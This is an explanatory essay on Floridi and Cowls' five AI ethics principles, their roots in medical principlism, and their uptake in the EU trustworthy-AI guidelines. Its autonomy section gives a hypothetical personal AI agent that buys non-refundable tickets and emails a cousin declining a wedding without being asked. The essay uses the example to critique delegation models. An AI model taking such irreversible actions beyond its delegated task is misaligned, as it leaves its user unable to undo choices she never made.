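# Floridi and Cowls' Five Principles for AI: Adapting Medical Ethics to AI Ethics

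## The four principles of medical ethics and how AI ethics came to borrow them

From about 2016, companies, governments, universities and campaign groups published dozens of documents setting out ethical principles for artificial intelligence (AI). Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, and Josh Cowls, then a doctoral researcher, argued that these lists largely reduce to the same five principles. Four come from medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (not doing harm), autonomy (people's power to decide for themselves) and justice (sharing benefits and burdens fairly). Floridi and Cowls added the fifth, explicability, which requires that people can understand how an AI system works and that someone is accountable for it. The best-known version of the scheme appears in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019). AI4People,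 a European forum on AI and society, had published an earlier version the year before.

By then ethicists had spent forty years working out how to use the four medical principles, and arguing about it.

### The Belmont Report and principlism

The four principles grew out of scandals in medical research. Nazi doctors experimented on concentration camp prisoners. In the United States, researchers in the Tuskegee syphilis study observed poor rural black men with the disease and withheld effective treatment long after it became generally available, so as not to interrupt the project. In 1974 the National Research Act set up a commission to identify the principles that should govern research on human beings. The commission set them out in the Belmont Report, dated April 1979. The US Department of Health and Human Services publishes the full text in *Read the Belmont Report*.

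The commission's members already had codes of conduct to work from, beginning with the one from the Nuremberg trials. But they wrote that rules often fail to cover complex situations, and sometimes conflict or are hard to interpret. They wanted broader principles that people could use to write and criticise rules, and they named three, without promising that these would settle every dispute. Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves and protecting those who cannot. In practice, it requires informed consent. Beneficence, in their usage, covers both avoiding harm and securing people's well-being, so applying it involves weighing risks against benefits. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits, and it governs the choice of subjects.

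The philosopher Tom Beauchamp was drafting the Belmont Report while writing a textbook, *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979), with James Childress, a scholar of religious ethics. The book has four principles, one more than the report, because it separates non-maleficence from beneficence, and it applies them to medicine and health care as a whole. Critics named the approach "principlism", and the name stuck. In an editorial marking the book's fortieth anniversary, also titled *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, Beauchamp and Childress trace the idea to lectures they gave together at Georgetown University in the mid-1970s. Beauchamp leaned towards consequentialism, which judges acts by their outcomes. Childress favoured a form of deontology, which holds that some duties bind whatever the outcome. They noticed that they could disagree about theory and still arrive at the same principles.

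Philosophers call such principles "mid-level" because they are more specific than a general moral theory but more general than a judgement about a single case. Their appeal was partly practical. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Bioethics* explains, the members of a hospital committee or a public commission are unlikely to agree on one moral theory, and the public has no obvious reason to submit to an ethicist's preferred theory. The usual defence of mid-level principles, which appears in A Companion to the Philosophy of Technology's *Specific Features of Medical Ethics*, is that any plausible moral theory will support some version of each principle, and that people who reflect on their everyday decisions will find that they already follow them.

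In later editions, Beauchamp and Childress also justified the four principles by appealing to a "common morality". This is a universal morality that all morally committed people accept, with rules such as telling the truth and keeping promises. They conclude that the principles hold in every society, although societies may reasonably apply them differently.

None of the four principles automatically overrides the others. Each is binding "prima facie", meaning that it holds unless a weightier moral consideration overrides it in a particular case. For example, officials may isolate an infectious patient who objects, and a doctor may break a confidence to warn someone in danger. Beauchamp and Childress have had to repeat this point for decades because some critics read their book as American individualism that ranks autonomy first. They answer that autonomy has "no more and no less weight than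 the others in the abstract".

### A patient refuses blood

Four unranked principles are not enough to decide a particular case, so principlism has two procedures for getting from principle to decision. The first is specification, which Beauchamp (2003), in *Methods and principles in biomedical ethics*, defines as making a general norm more definite, so that it guides action better, while keeping its original moral commitment. For example, "distribute resources justly" might become "do not use ethnicity or gender to decide who gets access". The second is balancing, which means judging which of two principles outweighs the other when they still conflict after specification.

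A standard teaching case illustrates both. A competent adult needs a blood transfusion to have the best chance of survival, but he refuses it because he is a Jehovah's Witness and believes that accepting blood will deprive him of eternal salvation. In *Applying the four principles*, Macklin (2003) discusses an analysis of this case by Raanan Gillon, a leading British supporter of the four principles, and then changes the facts to see whether the same answer still holds.

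"Respect autonomy" is too vague to apply, so the doctor first specifies it, narrowing it to something like "follow the refusal of a competent adult who understands the consequences and is not under pressure". To apply this version, the doctor has to find out whether the refusal is really the patient's own. Macklin mentions anecdotal reports of Witnesses who firmly refuse blood in front of family or a church elder but accept it when a physician speaks to them alone.

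Beneficence also has to be interpreted, because "do what benefits the patient" doesn't specify whose idea of benefit counts. Gillon uses the patient's idea. For a patient who believes in eternal life, losing it is a greater harm than dying sooner, so refusing treatment offers the better balance of benefit over harm. On this reading the principles agree and don't have to be balanced against each other. Much of the reasoning in the case therefore consists of interpreting the principles, which comes before any weighing.

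Macklin then changes the case so that the principles conflict again. The patient has four children, a wife with no job or marketable skills, and a small life insurance policy, and his family will lose its health cover if he dies. If beneficence extends to his family, it favours the transfusion while autonomy still favours refusal, and the doctor has to balance the two principles.

Beauchamp and Childress set six conditions for overriding a principle, which Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues (2024) summarise for AI developers in *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI*. There must be a stronger justification for the principle that prevails, a realistic chance of achieving the aim, and no morally preferable alternative. The infringement must be as small as the aim allows, its bad effects must be minimised, and everyone affected must be treated impartially. A forced transfusion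 might well save the man's life, which meets the second condition. It does badly on the third if doctors can offer a treatment without blood, as Gillon supposes they can, and transfusing a competent adult against his will hardly seems a small infringement.

The conditions do not settle the first point, whether the family's need is a stronger reason than the man's own choice. Macklin sides with the patient because physicians owe more to their patients than to third parties. She concedes that a physician who puts saving lives first would almost always decide otherwise. Beauchamp also accepts the adult's refusal. A two-year-old whose parents refuse on the child's behalf, however, has made no autonomous choice to respect. Beauchamp thinks doctors are morally required to overrule the parents in that case, and Macklin would also overrule them.

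The method narrows the options and makes people give reasons, but it leaves room for judgement. People who use it in medicine consider that acceptable, even a strength.

### Too many lists

In the late 2010s, AI ethics had many lists of principles but no shared set. Floridi and Cowls argued that the lists would be redundant if they were similar and would confuse the people writing laws and standards if they differed. They thought the worst outcome would be a "market for principles", in which an organisation chooses the list that suits it best. For example, a company that dislikes one list's privacy requirements could adopt another and still call itself ethical.

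Floridi and Cowls compared prominent lists of principles to see whether they shared one framework. They chose documents that were no more than three years old, concerned AI's effect on society as a whole, and came from reputable organisations with many kinds of stakeholders and at least national scope. This excluded guidelines for a single industry. Six documents qualified, and Floridi and Cowls counted 47 principles in them.

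| Document | Issuer and date | Principles counted | Missing from the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles | Future of Life Institute, 2017 | 18 of 23 | none |
| Montreal Declaration | University of Montreal, 2017 | part of 21 | none |
| Ethically Aligned Design, version 2 | IEEE, an engineers' association, 2017 | part of 21 | autonomy, justice |
| Statement on AI, Robotics and "Autonomous" Systems | European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, 2018 | part of 21 | none |
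| AI in the UK | House of Lords AI Committee, 2018 | 5 | none |
| Tenets | Partnership on AI, an alliance of companies, academics and civil society groups, 2018 | 3 of 8 | autonomy |

Floridi and Cowls excluded ten principles before sorting the remaining 47. They dropped five of the 23 Asilomar principles because those concern research practice within academia and industry. They kept only the first, sixth and seventh of the Partnership's eight tenets because the rest include the organisation's internal objectives. Asilomar therefore supplies 18 of the 47 principles, or 38 percent, while the Partnership supplies three and the House of Lords five. The other 21 come from the Montreal, IEEE and European Group documents.

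Asilomar's size affects the comparison less than it might seem, because Floridi and Cowls give a document one mark for each principle it contains in some form, however many times the principle appears. They award 27 of 30 possible marks. Beneficence, non-maleficence and explicability appear in all six documents, justice in five and autonomy in four. They describe each principle as present in "almost every" document, which somewhat overstates how often autonomy appears.

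### Did the medical template produce the convergence?

Floridi and Cowls call the overlap "impressive and reassuring", but they demonstrate it by comparing the documents with four headings taken from medical ethics. They briefly justify this choice by saying that bioethics resembles digital ethics more than any other area of applied ethics does, since both deal with new kinds of agents, patients and environments.

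The headings are very broad. Beneficence covers human well-being, the common good, human dignity and the preservation of the planet. Non-maleficence covers personal privacy, an AI arms race and AI systems that improve themselves, so a document about data protection and another about weapons can both be marked for it. Floridi and Cowls acknowledge that the meaning of each principle is contested and that similar terms often mean different things. They do not list which heading each of the 47 principles went under, so readers cannot check how each one was sorted. For explicability, they quote wording from five of the documents but none from Montreal, although it is also marked for that principle.

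Floridi and Cowls left gaps in the IEEE and Partnership rows, and they added a fifth heading because enough material fell outside the four principles of medical ethics. They could have avoided both by forcing the documents to fit, which counts in their favour. But adding a heading for whatever remains also makes it much easier to report that the five principles capture all 47.

In a larger survey from the same year, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) built their categories from the terms they found in 84 documents, including all six that Floridi and Cowls used, rather than starting from the medical principles. They arrived at eleven principles, none of which appears in every document.

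| Principle | Documents out of 84 |
|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 |
| Non-maleficence | 60 |
| Responsibility | 60 |
| Privacy | 47 |
| Beneficence | 41 |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 |
| Trust | 28 |
| Sustainability | 14 |
| Dignity | 13 |
| Solidarity | 6 |

Two of the four medical principles, beneficence and autonomy, appear in fewer than half of the documents. The most common principle is transparency, which is not one of the four.

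Some of the difference comes from how the principles are grouped, and someone who wanted to reduce the eleven principles to five could do so without much distortion. Floridi and Cowls count dignity and sustainability as beneficence. Counted that way, between 41 and 68 documents in the larger sample would include beneficence, depending on how many mention more than one of the three. Privacy would go under non-maleficence, solidarity under justice, and responsibility and transparency under explicability. Only trust has no obvious place among the five.

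Floridi and Cowls' table would have looked different with different headings, though. The Partnership on AI wants AI to "benefit and empower as many people as possible". Floridi and Cowls quote this under beneficence and list nothing from the Partnership under autonomy. Jobin and colleagues include "empowerment" among their terms for freedom and autonomy, so under their scheme the same sentence could also count as autonomy. Floridi and Cowls discuss reversibility under autonomy, as people's ability to take a decision back from a machine, while Jobin and colleagues put it under justice and fairness.

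Jobin and colleagues report convergence on the five principles that appear in more than half of their documents: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility and privacy. But they find that the documents differ on what these principles mean, why they matter and how to put them into practice. On transparency, for example, some organizations want disclosure of source code, others of how a system uses data, and others of its limitations. Data protection offices and non-profits tend to propose audits, while companies propose most of the technical solutions.

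On this evidence, the people who wrote AI principles in the late 2010s were worried about much the same topics, and the medical headings are a serviceable way to sort them. But a table of marks doesn't show that the writers agreed on what ethical AI requires, and the medical template made their agreement look tidier than it was.

### Whose principles?

A second doubt concerns who wrote the lists. Floridi and Cowls acknowledge that all six came either from initiatives with global scope or from Western liberal democracies, and that the framework would benefit from the perspectives of regions and cultures with little or no representation in the sample, China in particular. Jobin and colleagues' larger survey does not fill this gap. The United States and the United Kingdom issued 34 of its 84 documents, no African or South American country issued one independently, and China is absent from its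 list of issuing countries.

This is awkward for a framework rooted in the common morality. If everyone shares the four principles, they should also appear in a wider sample, and a narrow sample cannot show whether they do.

In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used people's choices between AI systems to estimate how strongly each of Jobin and colleagues' eleven principles attracted users. They recruited 829 people online: 246 in the United States, 228 in Germany, 205 in China and 150 in Australia. Each participant imagined one of three situations (a medical diagnosis, a bank loan application or a course of study) and then chose between two AI systems eleven times. Each system came with four short descriptions, such as "designed to be fair in operation", drawn at random from a set covering the eleven principles.

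Privacy had the highest overall weight (0.23), followed by justice and fairness (0.18) and transparency (0.16). Non-maleficence scored 0.14, beneficence 0.08, and freedom and autonomy 0.05. Sustainability scored no higher than solidarity, which was the zero point of the scale.

The ranking of the principles varied by country and by how the AI was used. Australians gave far more weight than average to non-maleficence and privacy. Chinese participants ranked privacy fifth, behind justice, transparency, responsibility and trust. Germans did not differ significantly from the average on any principle. Participants gave non-maleficence more weight in the medical setting and ranked justice first for bank loans. When Carroll and colleagues grouped participants by their choices alone, the largest group, 47 percent, showed no clear preference for any principle except responsibility.

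These figures should be treated with some caution. The principles explained only a small part of people's choices. Nine of the eleven Chinese weights are below average, but in this kind of model a low weight can mean either that people care less about a principle or that they choose more haphazardly. The order of the principles within China is therefore safer evidence than the size of their weights. The Chinese participants also came from a different recruitment platform and were on average almost ten years younger than the Americans. Because everyone chose among the same eleven principles, the experiment could not reveal a value that the mostly Western lists had left out.

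Principlism's founders expected the balance between principles to vary across cases and societies, so differences in weight don't count against the theory, though they are a problem for anyone hoping to derive priorities from a universal list. The low score for autonomy is more surprising, since critics often accuse medical ethics of putting it first. Of the four medical principles, autonomy is the least common in Floridi and Cowls' six documents and in Jobin and colleagues' 84, and it mattered least to these users.

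## Beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice in AI and in the EU guidelines

A doctor applying the four principles usually knows who the patient is and who is giving the treatment. Neither is clear with AI, and most of Floridi and Cowls' changes to the principles follow from that. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues had already explained some of these changes at greater length in *AI4People—An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society* (2018), a report for the AI4People forum.

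### Beneficence

In medicine, beneficence is a duty to act for the good of a particular patient, and the doctor can ask that patient what would count as a benefit.

Floridi and Cowls extend beneficence to humanity and the planet, but the documents they draw on differ about who should benefit. The Montreal Declaration's principle covers "the well-being of all sentient creatures", including animals, while the IEEE's covers human well-being. The House of Lords committee and the Asilomar signatories appeal to the common good, and the European Group on Ethics adds future generations. Floridi and Cowls count all of these as beneficence. Yet software that helps a poultry farm keep more hens in less space might satisfy the IEEE's principle by making food cheaper, but violate the Montreal Declaration's by harming the hens.

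Nobody can ask humanity what it wants in the way a doctor can ask a patient, either. Floridi and colleagues don't treat this as a difficulty when they suggest that an algorithmic system could encourage people to make drastic cuts in harmful emissions. In their view, society would have chosen the system rather than had it imposed from outside, much as a dieter chooses not to buy chocolate. The comparison is weak because a dieter binds only himself, while a society that adopts such a system also binds the people who voted against it. Those voters are more like a patient whose doctor has decided what is good for him.

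### Non-maleficence

In medicine, non-maleficence is a doctor's duty not to harm the patient. In the AI documents, the most common harm is loss of privacy. Five of the six list privacy as a principle, and the IEEE includes it under human rights. The Asilomar Principles also warn about an arms race and self-improving AI, and urge caution about the upper limits of future capabilities, which Floridi and Cowls call "capability caution".

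Floridi and Cowls then ask whether the people who develop AI or the technology itself is supposed to refrain from doing harm, "whether it is Frankenstein or his monster". They leave the question open in the 2019 article. In the 2018 report, Floridi and colleagues had answered that there is no need to choose, since the point is to prevent harm, whether it comes from human intent or a machine's unpredicted behaviour.

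That is a sensible answer for a regulator, but it changes the principle. A doctor can usually satisfy the medical version by refraining from harmful acts. Preventing harm that others might cause can require action, so Beauchamp and Childress class it under beneficence.

In an AI arms race, it matters whether non-maleficence means not causing harm or preventing it. Suppose a laboratory believes that a more capable system would be dangerous and that a less careful rival is about to build one. The laboratory should stop if the principle means not causing harm, but if it means preventing harm, the laboratory can argue that it ought to build the system first and more safely. Floridi and Cowls do not specify which meaning they intend, so the principle can support either course.

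### Autonomy

Floridi and colleagues point out that patients mostly lose their autonomy against their will, when they lack the mental capacity to decide about treatment. People who adopt AI give up some of their decisions willingly, so the principle of autonomy in AI has to cover how much decision-making they hand over and whether they can take it back.

The four documents that mention autonomy treat it differently. The European Group says that machines must not impair people's freedom to set their own standards and live by them. The House of Lords committee asks only that nobody give AI the power to hurt, destroy or deceive people. The Asilomar Principles state that humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions". The Montreal Declaration calls for promoting the autonomy of human beings and controlling that of computer systems, using the same word for a person's right to decide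 and a machine's capacity to act without supervision.

Floridi and Cowls propose a "decide-to-delegate" model of autonomy. People should keep the power to decide which decisions to make themselves. They may hand over the others when there is an overriding reason, such as a machine doing the job better, but they should always be able to take those decisions back. Their example is a pilot who can switch off the autopilot and regain full control of the aeroplane.

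The autopilot suits the model unusually well because the pilot is trained, sits at the controls and can fly the rest of the route by hand. But Floridi and colleagues warn elsewhere in the 2018 report that automation can erode skills in aviation and medical diagnosis, and that this loss becomes dangerous when the system fails. Being able to switch off the autopilot is less useful to a pilot who is badly out of practice.

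Personal AI agents available in 2026, which send email and make purchases for their users, are a harder case. Suppose a user asks one to arrange a weekend with her parents. The agent buys non-refundable train tickets, notices a clash in her calendar and emails a cousin to say she can't come to his wedding. She can switch the agent off whenever she likes, so the delegation is overridable, as the model requires. But switching it off only prevents further decisions, and by then she has paid for the tickets and the cousin has read the message. She also never decided to delegate the question of the wedding, which the agent came across while arranging the weekend.

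The obvious remedy is for the agent to ask before it buys or sends anything. But the user delegated the task to save effort, and if she has to approve forty small steps, she may start approving them without reading. A better specification would sort actions by how hard they are to undo and require approval only for those that are hardest to undo. Floridi and Cowls' condition that any delegation should remain "overridable in principle" does not distinguish reversible actions from irreversible ones.

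### Justice

Justice in medicine usually concerns the distribution of resources, from experimental treatments to ordinary health care. Floridi and colleagues find three aims under justice in the AI documents: correcting past wrongs such as discrimination, making sure people share the benefits of AI, and preventing new harms such as damage to existing social structures. The last two aims are close to beneficence and non-maleficence, respectively.

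The overlap between the principles affects how statements are sorted under them. The 2018 report cites the Partnership on AI's sentence about benefiting and empowering people as an example of beneficence, then a few paragraphs later presents the same words as Asilomar's view of justice.

The European Group is the only one of the six issuers to mention solidarity, by which it means systems of mutual assistance such as social insurance and health care. The justice principle is hardest to apply here, because "preserve solidarity" can conflict with "avoid unfairness", which Floridi and Cowls put under the same heading. For example, a health insurer might use an AI that predicts each customer's future illnesses accurately and without bias against any group. Charging customers according to their own risk looks fair in one sense, and healthy customers would pay less. But those who are likely to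 fall ill might no longer be able to afford cover, and they would lose the mutual assistance that the European Group wanted to protect.

Floridi and Cowls end their discussion of justice by asking whether "we" are the patient receiving the treatment of AI, the doctor prescribing it, or both. They answer that it depends on who "we" are, since a small fraction of humanity is developing technologies that transform almost everyone else's lives. In the insurance case, the customers are patients because someone else chose the system for them. But as voters they could ban that kind of pricing, which would make them doctors too. The medical principles assume these roles are mostly separate. Floridi and Cowls take the confusion between them as a reason for adding explicability.

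### AI4People's recommendations and the EU draft

AI4People started in February 2018. Floridi chaired its scientific committee of twelve experts, and Cowls was the rapporteur. The report came out that November with the five principles and 20 recommendations, mostly for European policymakers, in four groups:

- **Assess** (three recommendations). One asks governments to work out, with public participation, which tasks and decisions nobody should delegate to AI.
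- **Develop** (eight). These include a European oversight agency modelled on the European Medicines Agency, with monitoring of AI products after release, and a process for compensating people whom AI has wronged.
- **Incentivise** (six). One would fund AI that is "environmentally friendly", which the committee defines as good for the environment and not merely sustainable.
- **Support** (three). One proposes codes of conduct for data and AI professionals, like those of doctors and lawyers.

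The recommendation on delegation goes beyond the decide-to-delegate model because it would let society stop people from delegating some decisions to AI, even if they wanted to.

In June 2018 the European Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI and gave it nine months to write ethics guidelines. Of the group's 52 members, 23 came from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, according to slides from a European Parliament (2019) panel. Floridi was a member.

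The High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 18 December 2018, about three weeks after the AI4People report. The draft contains all five principles under AI4People's names, each with a motto such as "Do Good" or "Be Fair". The group wrote that AI4People had "proposed and justified" them, and cited Beauchamp and Childress in a footnote for the original medical principles.

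The group also based the principles on the fundamental rights in the EU's treaties and Charter. Its worked example starts from the right to human dignity. Because people have inherent worth, they should be free to make choices about their own lives, which is the principle of autonomy. Informed consent puts that principle into practice. The result closely resembles medical ethics, although the reasoning begins in European law.

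The draft is more exact about autonomy than Floridi and Cowls' article. It includes the right to know about direct or indirect interaction with an AI system, to opt out and to withdraw. The right to know would help the cousin who received the agent's email and had delegated nothing.

### What happened to beneficence

The draft drew more than 500 comments in a public consultation. On 8 April 2019, the group presented its final text, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which has four principles.

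| Floridi and Cowls | Draft, December 2018 | Final guidelines, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | Beneficence ("Do Good") | no matching principle |
| Non-maleficence | Non-maleficence ("Do no Harm") | Prevention of harm |
| Autonomy | Autonomy ("Preserve Human Agency") | Respect for human autonomy |
| Justice | Justice ("Be Fair") | Fairness |
| Explicability | Explicability ("Operate transparently") | Explicability |

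From these four principles the group derived seven requirements for AI systems:

1. human agency and oversight
2. technical robustness and safety
3. privacy and data governance
4. transparency
5. diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
6. societal and environmental well-being
7. accountability

Much of beneficence reappears in the sixth requirement of the final guidelines, which covers sustainability, environmental friendliness, social impact and democracy. The December draft had included beneficence as a principle, but none of its ten requirements concerned well-being. By April, the group had stopped treating the good of society as a basic principle and made it something for developers to check.

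In theory, dropping beneficence weakens the final guidelines, because they contain no separate duty to do good. Well-being has to follow from preventing harm, fairness and the other two principles. A company could build a harmless, fair and well-explained system for selling people more trainers without breaching any of the four. The draft might not have stopped the company either, since the group's idea of beneficence included "value creation and wealth maximization". The draft also already treated damage to animals and the environment as a kind of harm, so the principle of preventing harm could cover that part of beneficence.

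It is unclear why the group dropped beneficence. Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, names the principle as one of the most controversial points in the discussions. She coordinated the group and was well placed to know the reasons, but she records the dispute in a footnote without giving the arguments. She adds that members' positions on such points often did not follow the interests they represented, which counts against the simple explanation that companies removed a duty they disliked. The turn to fundamental rights can't fully explain the change either, because the draft was already based on those rights and still included beneficence.

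Floridi and Cowls credit the expert group with all five principles. Their table has a single row for the group, and they cite the draft and the final text together. The five marks are right for the draft, but they are right for the final text only if a requirement counts as a principle, which is possible given how generously Floridi and Cowls assign marks. Their statement in the same article that the guidelines "largely adopted" the framework is more accurate.

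### What fundamental rights changed

The appeal to rights helped the group's 52 members agree. Their rules called for adoption by consensus, and Smuha describes the rights-based approach as an important step towards common ground. This approach also changed what developers may do when principles conflict.

The group wrote in its draft that there was "no set way" to deal with trade-offs. Commenters asked for more guidance, and the final text has a section on them. In it, the group states that "certain fundamental rights and correlated principles are absolute", with human dignity as the example, and that nobody may balance these against other considerations. If no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, developers should not go ahead with the system in that form. Treating some principles as absolute departs from principlism, in which any principle can give way to a weightier one. Floridi and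 Cowls had put dignity under beneficence, where it could be weighed like everything else.

The group also separated law from ethics more clearly, after commenters complained that the draft conflated them. In the final version, trustworthy AI must be lawful, ethical and robust, and following the ethical principles does not excuse anyone from the law. The guidelines are voluntary, and binding rules came later in the EU AI Act.

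Some members thought the final text conceded too much. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, one of the 52, worked with Urs Bergmann of the retailer Zalando on a list of uses that Europe should rule out, including citizen scoring, AI systems that hide what they are, and research on autonomous weapons. Klöver and Fanta interviewed several members for *No red lines* and report that industry representatives successfully pressed the group to delete the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable". Metzinger complained that no non-negotiable principles were left. The sentence about dignity makes this literally false, but his complaint has force in practice, because an absolute principle constrains developers very little until someone specifies which systems would violate it. Autonomous weapons and covert AI remain in the guidelines only as "critical concerns".

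### How much influence can be shown

The High-Level Expert Group on AI acknowledged AI4People's influence on its December draft, so that influence is beyond doubt. The best evidence that AI4People also influenced the final guidelines is their vocabulary. The draft credited AI4People with the concept of "explicability" and with "environmental friendliness", a stronger idea than sustainability, and both terms remain in the final text. Autonomy and fairness are much weaker evidence, because the group could have found them almost anywhere. Smuha reports that the group's first theoretical input was the European Group's statement, which members discussed in June 2018, five months before AI4People published. That statement was also one of the six documents behind the five principles, so its ideas could have reached the guidelines both directly and through AI4People.

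The adoption was not an independent endorsement either, because Floridi and Virginia Dignum co-wrote the AI4People report and also sat on the expert group that wrote the guidelines. They could not dictate the result, as the loss of beneficence shows, but they had some leverage. Klöver and Fanta report that both threatened to withdraw if the guidelines kept a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems becoming independent of human control. The section was reduced to a footnote. Floridi's reported threat seems inconsistent with his own framework, which treats caution about future capabilities as part of non-maleficence.

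The last link is to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which adopted its AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. Floridi and Cowls write that the EU guidelines influenced the 2019 text, which reached 42 countries, and they mark that text as covering all five principles. They quote no passages to support either claim. The figure of 42 measures the reach of the OECD's principles, not how many governments chose Floridi and Cowls' framework.

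At the end of the 2019 article, Floridi and Cowls disclose their AI4People roles, Floridi's seat on the expert group, and support for his work from Facebook, Google and PETRAS, a publicly funded British research programme on the Internet of Things. Cowls held a doctoral studentship from the Alan Turing Institute. The disclosure does not show that company money shaped any of the principles, though Facebook and Google had an obvious interest in how Europe would govern AI.

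Below the six original documents, Floridi and Cowls' table adds rows for AI4People, the expert group and the OECD, and marks all three as covering all five principles. The AI4People report is Floridi and Cowls' own work, Floridi helped write the expert group's guidelines, and they say those guidelines influenced the OECD. Because of these overlapping roles, the three rows add almost nothing to the case that separate groups arrived at the same five principles, though they show how far the framework may have spread.

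## Explicability as a fifth principle

Explicability has two parts. Intelligibility answers the question "how does it work?", and accountability answers "who is responsible for the way it works?"

A system can be intelligible without being accountable, and vice versa. Suppose a lender refuses everyone who earns less than 3,000 euros a month. Anyone can understand that rule, but if the lender and its software supplier blame each other for the threshold, a rejected applicant has nobody to hold responsible. A hospital, by contrast, might read scans with a neural network that nobody can follow, but appoint a director who answers for its mistakes and compensates patients.

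### The enabling argument

Floridi and colleagues present explicability as an enabling principle, meaning one that makes it possible to apply or fulfil the others. Their argument in the 2018 AI4People report has three premises:

1. To judge whether AI is doing good or harm, people must understand what it is doing to society and in which ways.
2. To decide whether to delegate a decision, people must know how the AI would act in their place.
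3. To hold anyone accountable for a bad outcome, people need some understanding of why it happened.

The first premise covers beneficence and non-maleficence, the second autonomy and the third justice. If all three are true, nobody can properly apply the four medical principles to AI without explicability.

A much-discussed pneumonia model supports the argument. The machine-learning model, which the computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues revisited in 2015, predicted each patient's risk of death and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. In its training data, pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often, because doctors had sent them to intensive care and treated them aggressively. A doctor who relied on the model to decide which patients to admit would send those with asthma home, without the treatment that had kept such patients alive.

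More testing on the same hospital's records would not reveal the problem, since the asthma patients survived in those records too. Someone has to notice that the model lowers its risk estimate for patients with asthma and know enough medicine to object. Until then, the doctor cannot judge the harm (premise 1) and does not know what she is delegating (premise 2). If a patient dies at home, investigators will need to know what the model contributed before they can blame its developers, the hospital or the doctor (premise 3).

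Doctors can correct the asthma pattern once they have seen it, but the model's original developers were more worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed.

Not all of the premises require people to look inside the model, however. The doctor could enter the same patient twice, with and without asthma, and compare the predictions. That would show her how the model acts, which is all that premise 2 requires, but only if she thought to test asthma. A hospital could also discover the harm by counting deaths after it adopted the model, but intelligibility would let it find the problem before anyone died.

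### Decisions or systems?

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. He asks his daughter why she hit her brother, but she doesn't owe him a reason when she suddenly starts dancing, and it would be strange to require that children in general be "explicable". Similarly, a bank should explain why it refused a loan, whether a clerk or an algorithm made the decision. Robbins adds that a principle specifying which decisions need explaining is no longer about AI.

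He is right about where the need comes from, and Floridi and colleagues had partly conceded this by recommending explicability for systems that make "socially significant decisions". But a bank that has bought an opaque system cannot explain a decision when a customer later asks. Someone has to plan for explanations when building or choosing the system, so a requirement to explain decisions becomes a duty for developers and buyers.

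Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, treats explicability as a prima facie duty to make machine-learning algorithms explicable when people use them in morally significant situations. This version of the duty survives most of Robbins's objection. Like the four medical principles, it can give way to other considerations, such as accuracy in medical diagnosis or speed in an emergency.

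Robbins and Cheon also disagree about who should receive the explanation. Robbins thinks it should help a human accept, disregard, challenge or overrule the output, so it should go to the person using the system. A heat map of a brain scan may help a physician but would probably be useless to the patient. Cheon thinks people affected by a decision need explanations too, so that they have good grounds for trusting it. Robbins objects that a loan applicant can't tell whether her debt-to-income ratio justified a refusal. Even if that is true, she could still use the explanation to check whether the bank has the wrong figure for her debts.

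### The emergency call tool

Robbins also argues that a principle of explicability would block useful, low-risk AI. Nobody needs to know why a program chose a move in the board game Go. His most serious example is a tool that listens to emergency calls and alerts the operator to signs of cardiac arrest. It recognises cardiac arrests with 93 percent accuracy, against 73 percent for human operators, and on average 30 seconds sooner. Robbins claims that it "cannot" cause harm, because at worst it misses a cardiac arrest that the operator would have had to spot without it.

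That is true only if the operator keeps listening as carefully as before. Suppose 100 callers report real cardiac arrests, and the percentages are the shares that the tool and the operators recognise. The tool then recognises 93, and operators alone recognise 73. If operators come to assume that there is no cardiac arrest whenever the tool gives no alert, they will miss the seven that it misses. Without the tool, they would have caught about five of those seven, assuming that the tool and the operators make their mistakes independently. The tool still saves time and identifies 20 more cases overall, but about five people lose help that they would have had without it. Robbins acknowledges this kind of over-reliance in a footnote but does not withdraw the claim in the main text. The accuracy figures also don't measure how often a false alarm sends out an ambulance that someone else needs.

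The tool can cause harm, but it may still be well worth using without an explanation. An operator has no time to study an explanation during a cardiac arrest. Training operators not to be reassured by the tool's silence would be more useful.

Experiments support the concern about how people use accurate tools. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) describes one in which participants tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Their accuracy was 55.5 percent alone and 53.9 percent with advice from an AI that was 86 percent accurate, because they usually kept their own answer when the AI disagreed. In another study, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Those with an 85 percent accurate AI did worse and put in less effort than those with a 75 percent accurate one.

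Buijsman reports that common explanation methods brought little or no improvement in several studies, although explanations designed to make the AI's answer easier to check helped in a few others. He recommends changing the AI's role instead. One health insurer's system pays straightforward claims automatically and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without AI assistance. Anyone whose claim is rejected can then get reasons from the person who rejected it. This meets Robbins's demand that decisions be explicable, even though the system that sorted the claims is opaque.

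### The catch-22

The "catch" in Robbins's title is that if people can check an AI's reasons for a decision, they don't need machine learning. To check the reasons, they must already know which ones are acceptable, and programmers could then write those into ordinary software, whose workings are open to inspection.

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, reply that people can know which considerations matter without knowing how much each should count. A law school might agree to judge applicants only on college grades and admission test scores, but still need machine learning to find the combination that best identifies talented students.

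Another reply to Robbins draws on the pneumonia model. A doctor who cannot list all the good reasons to send a patient home, let alone write a program that weighs them, can still see that asthma is a bad one. Robbins's dilemma therefore holds only where people could list every acceptable reason. This reply does not solve the harder problem that a model may rely on patterns no human would recognise as reasons.

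### A principle or a requirement?

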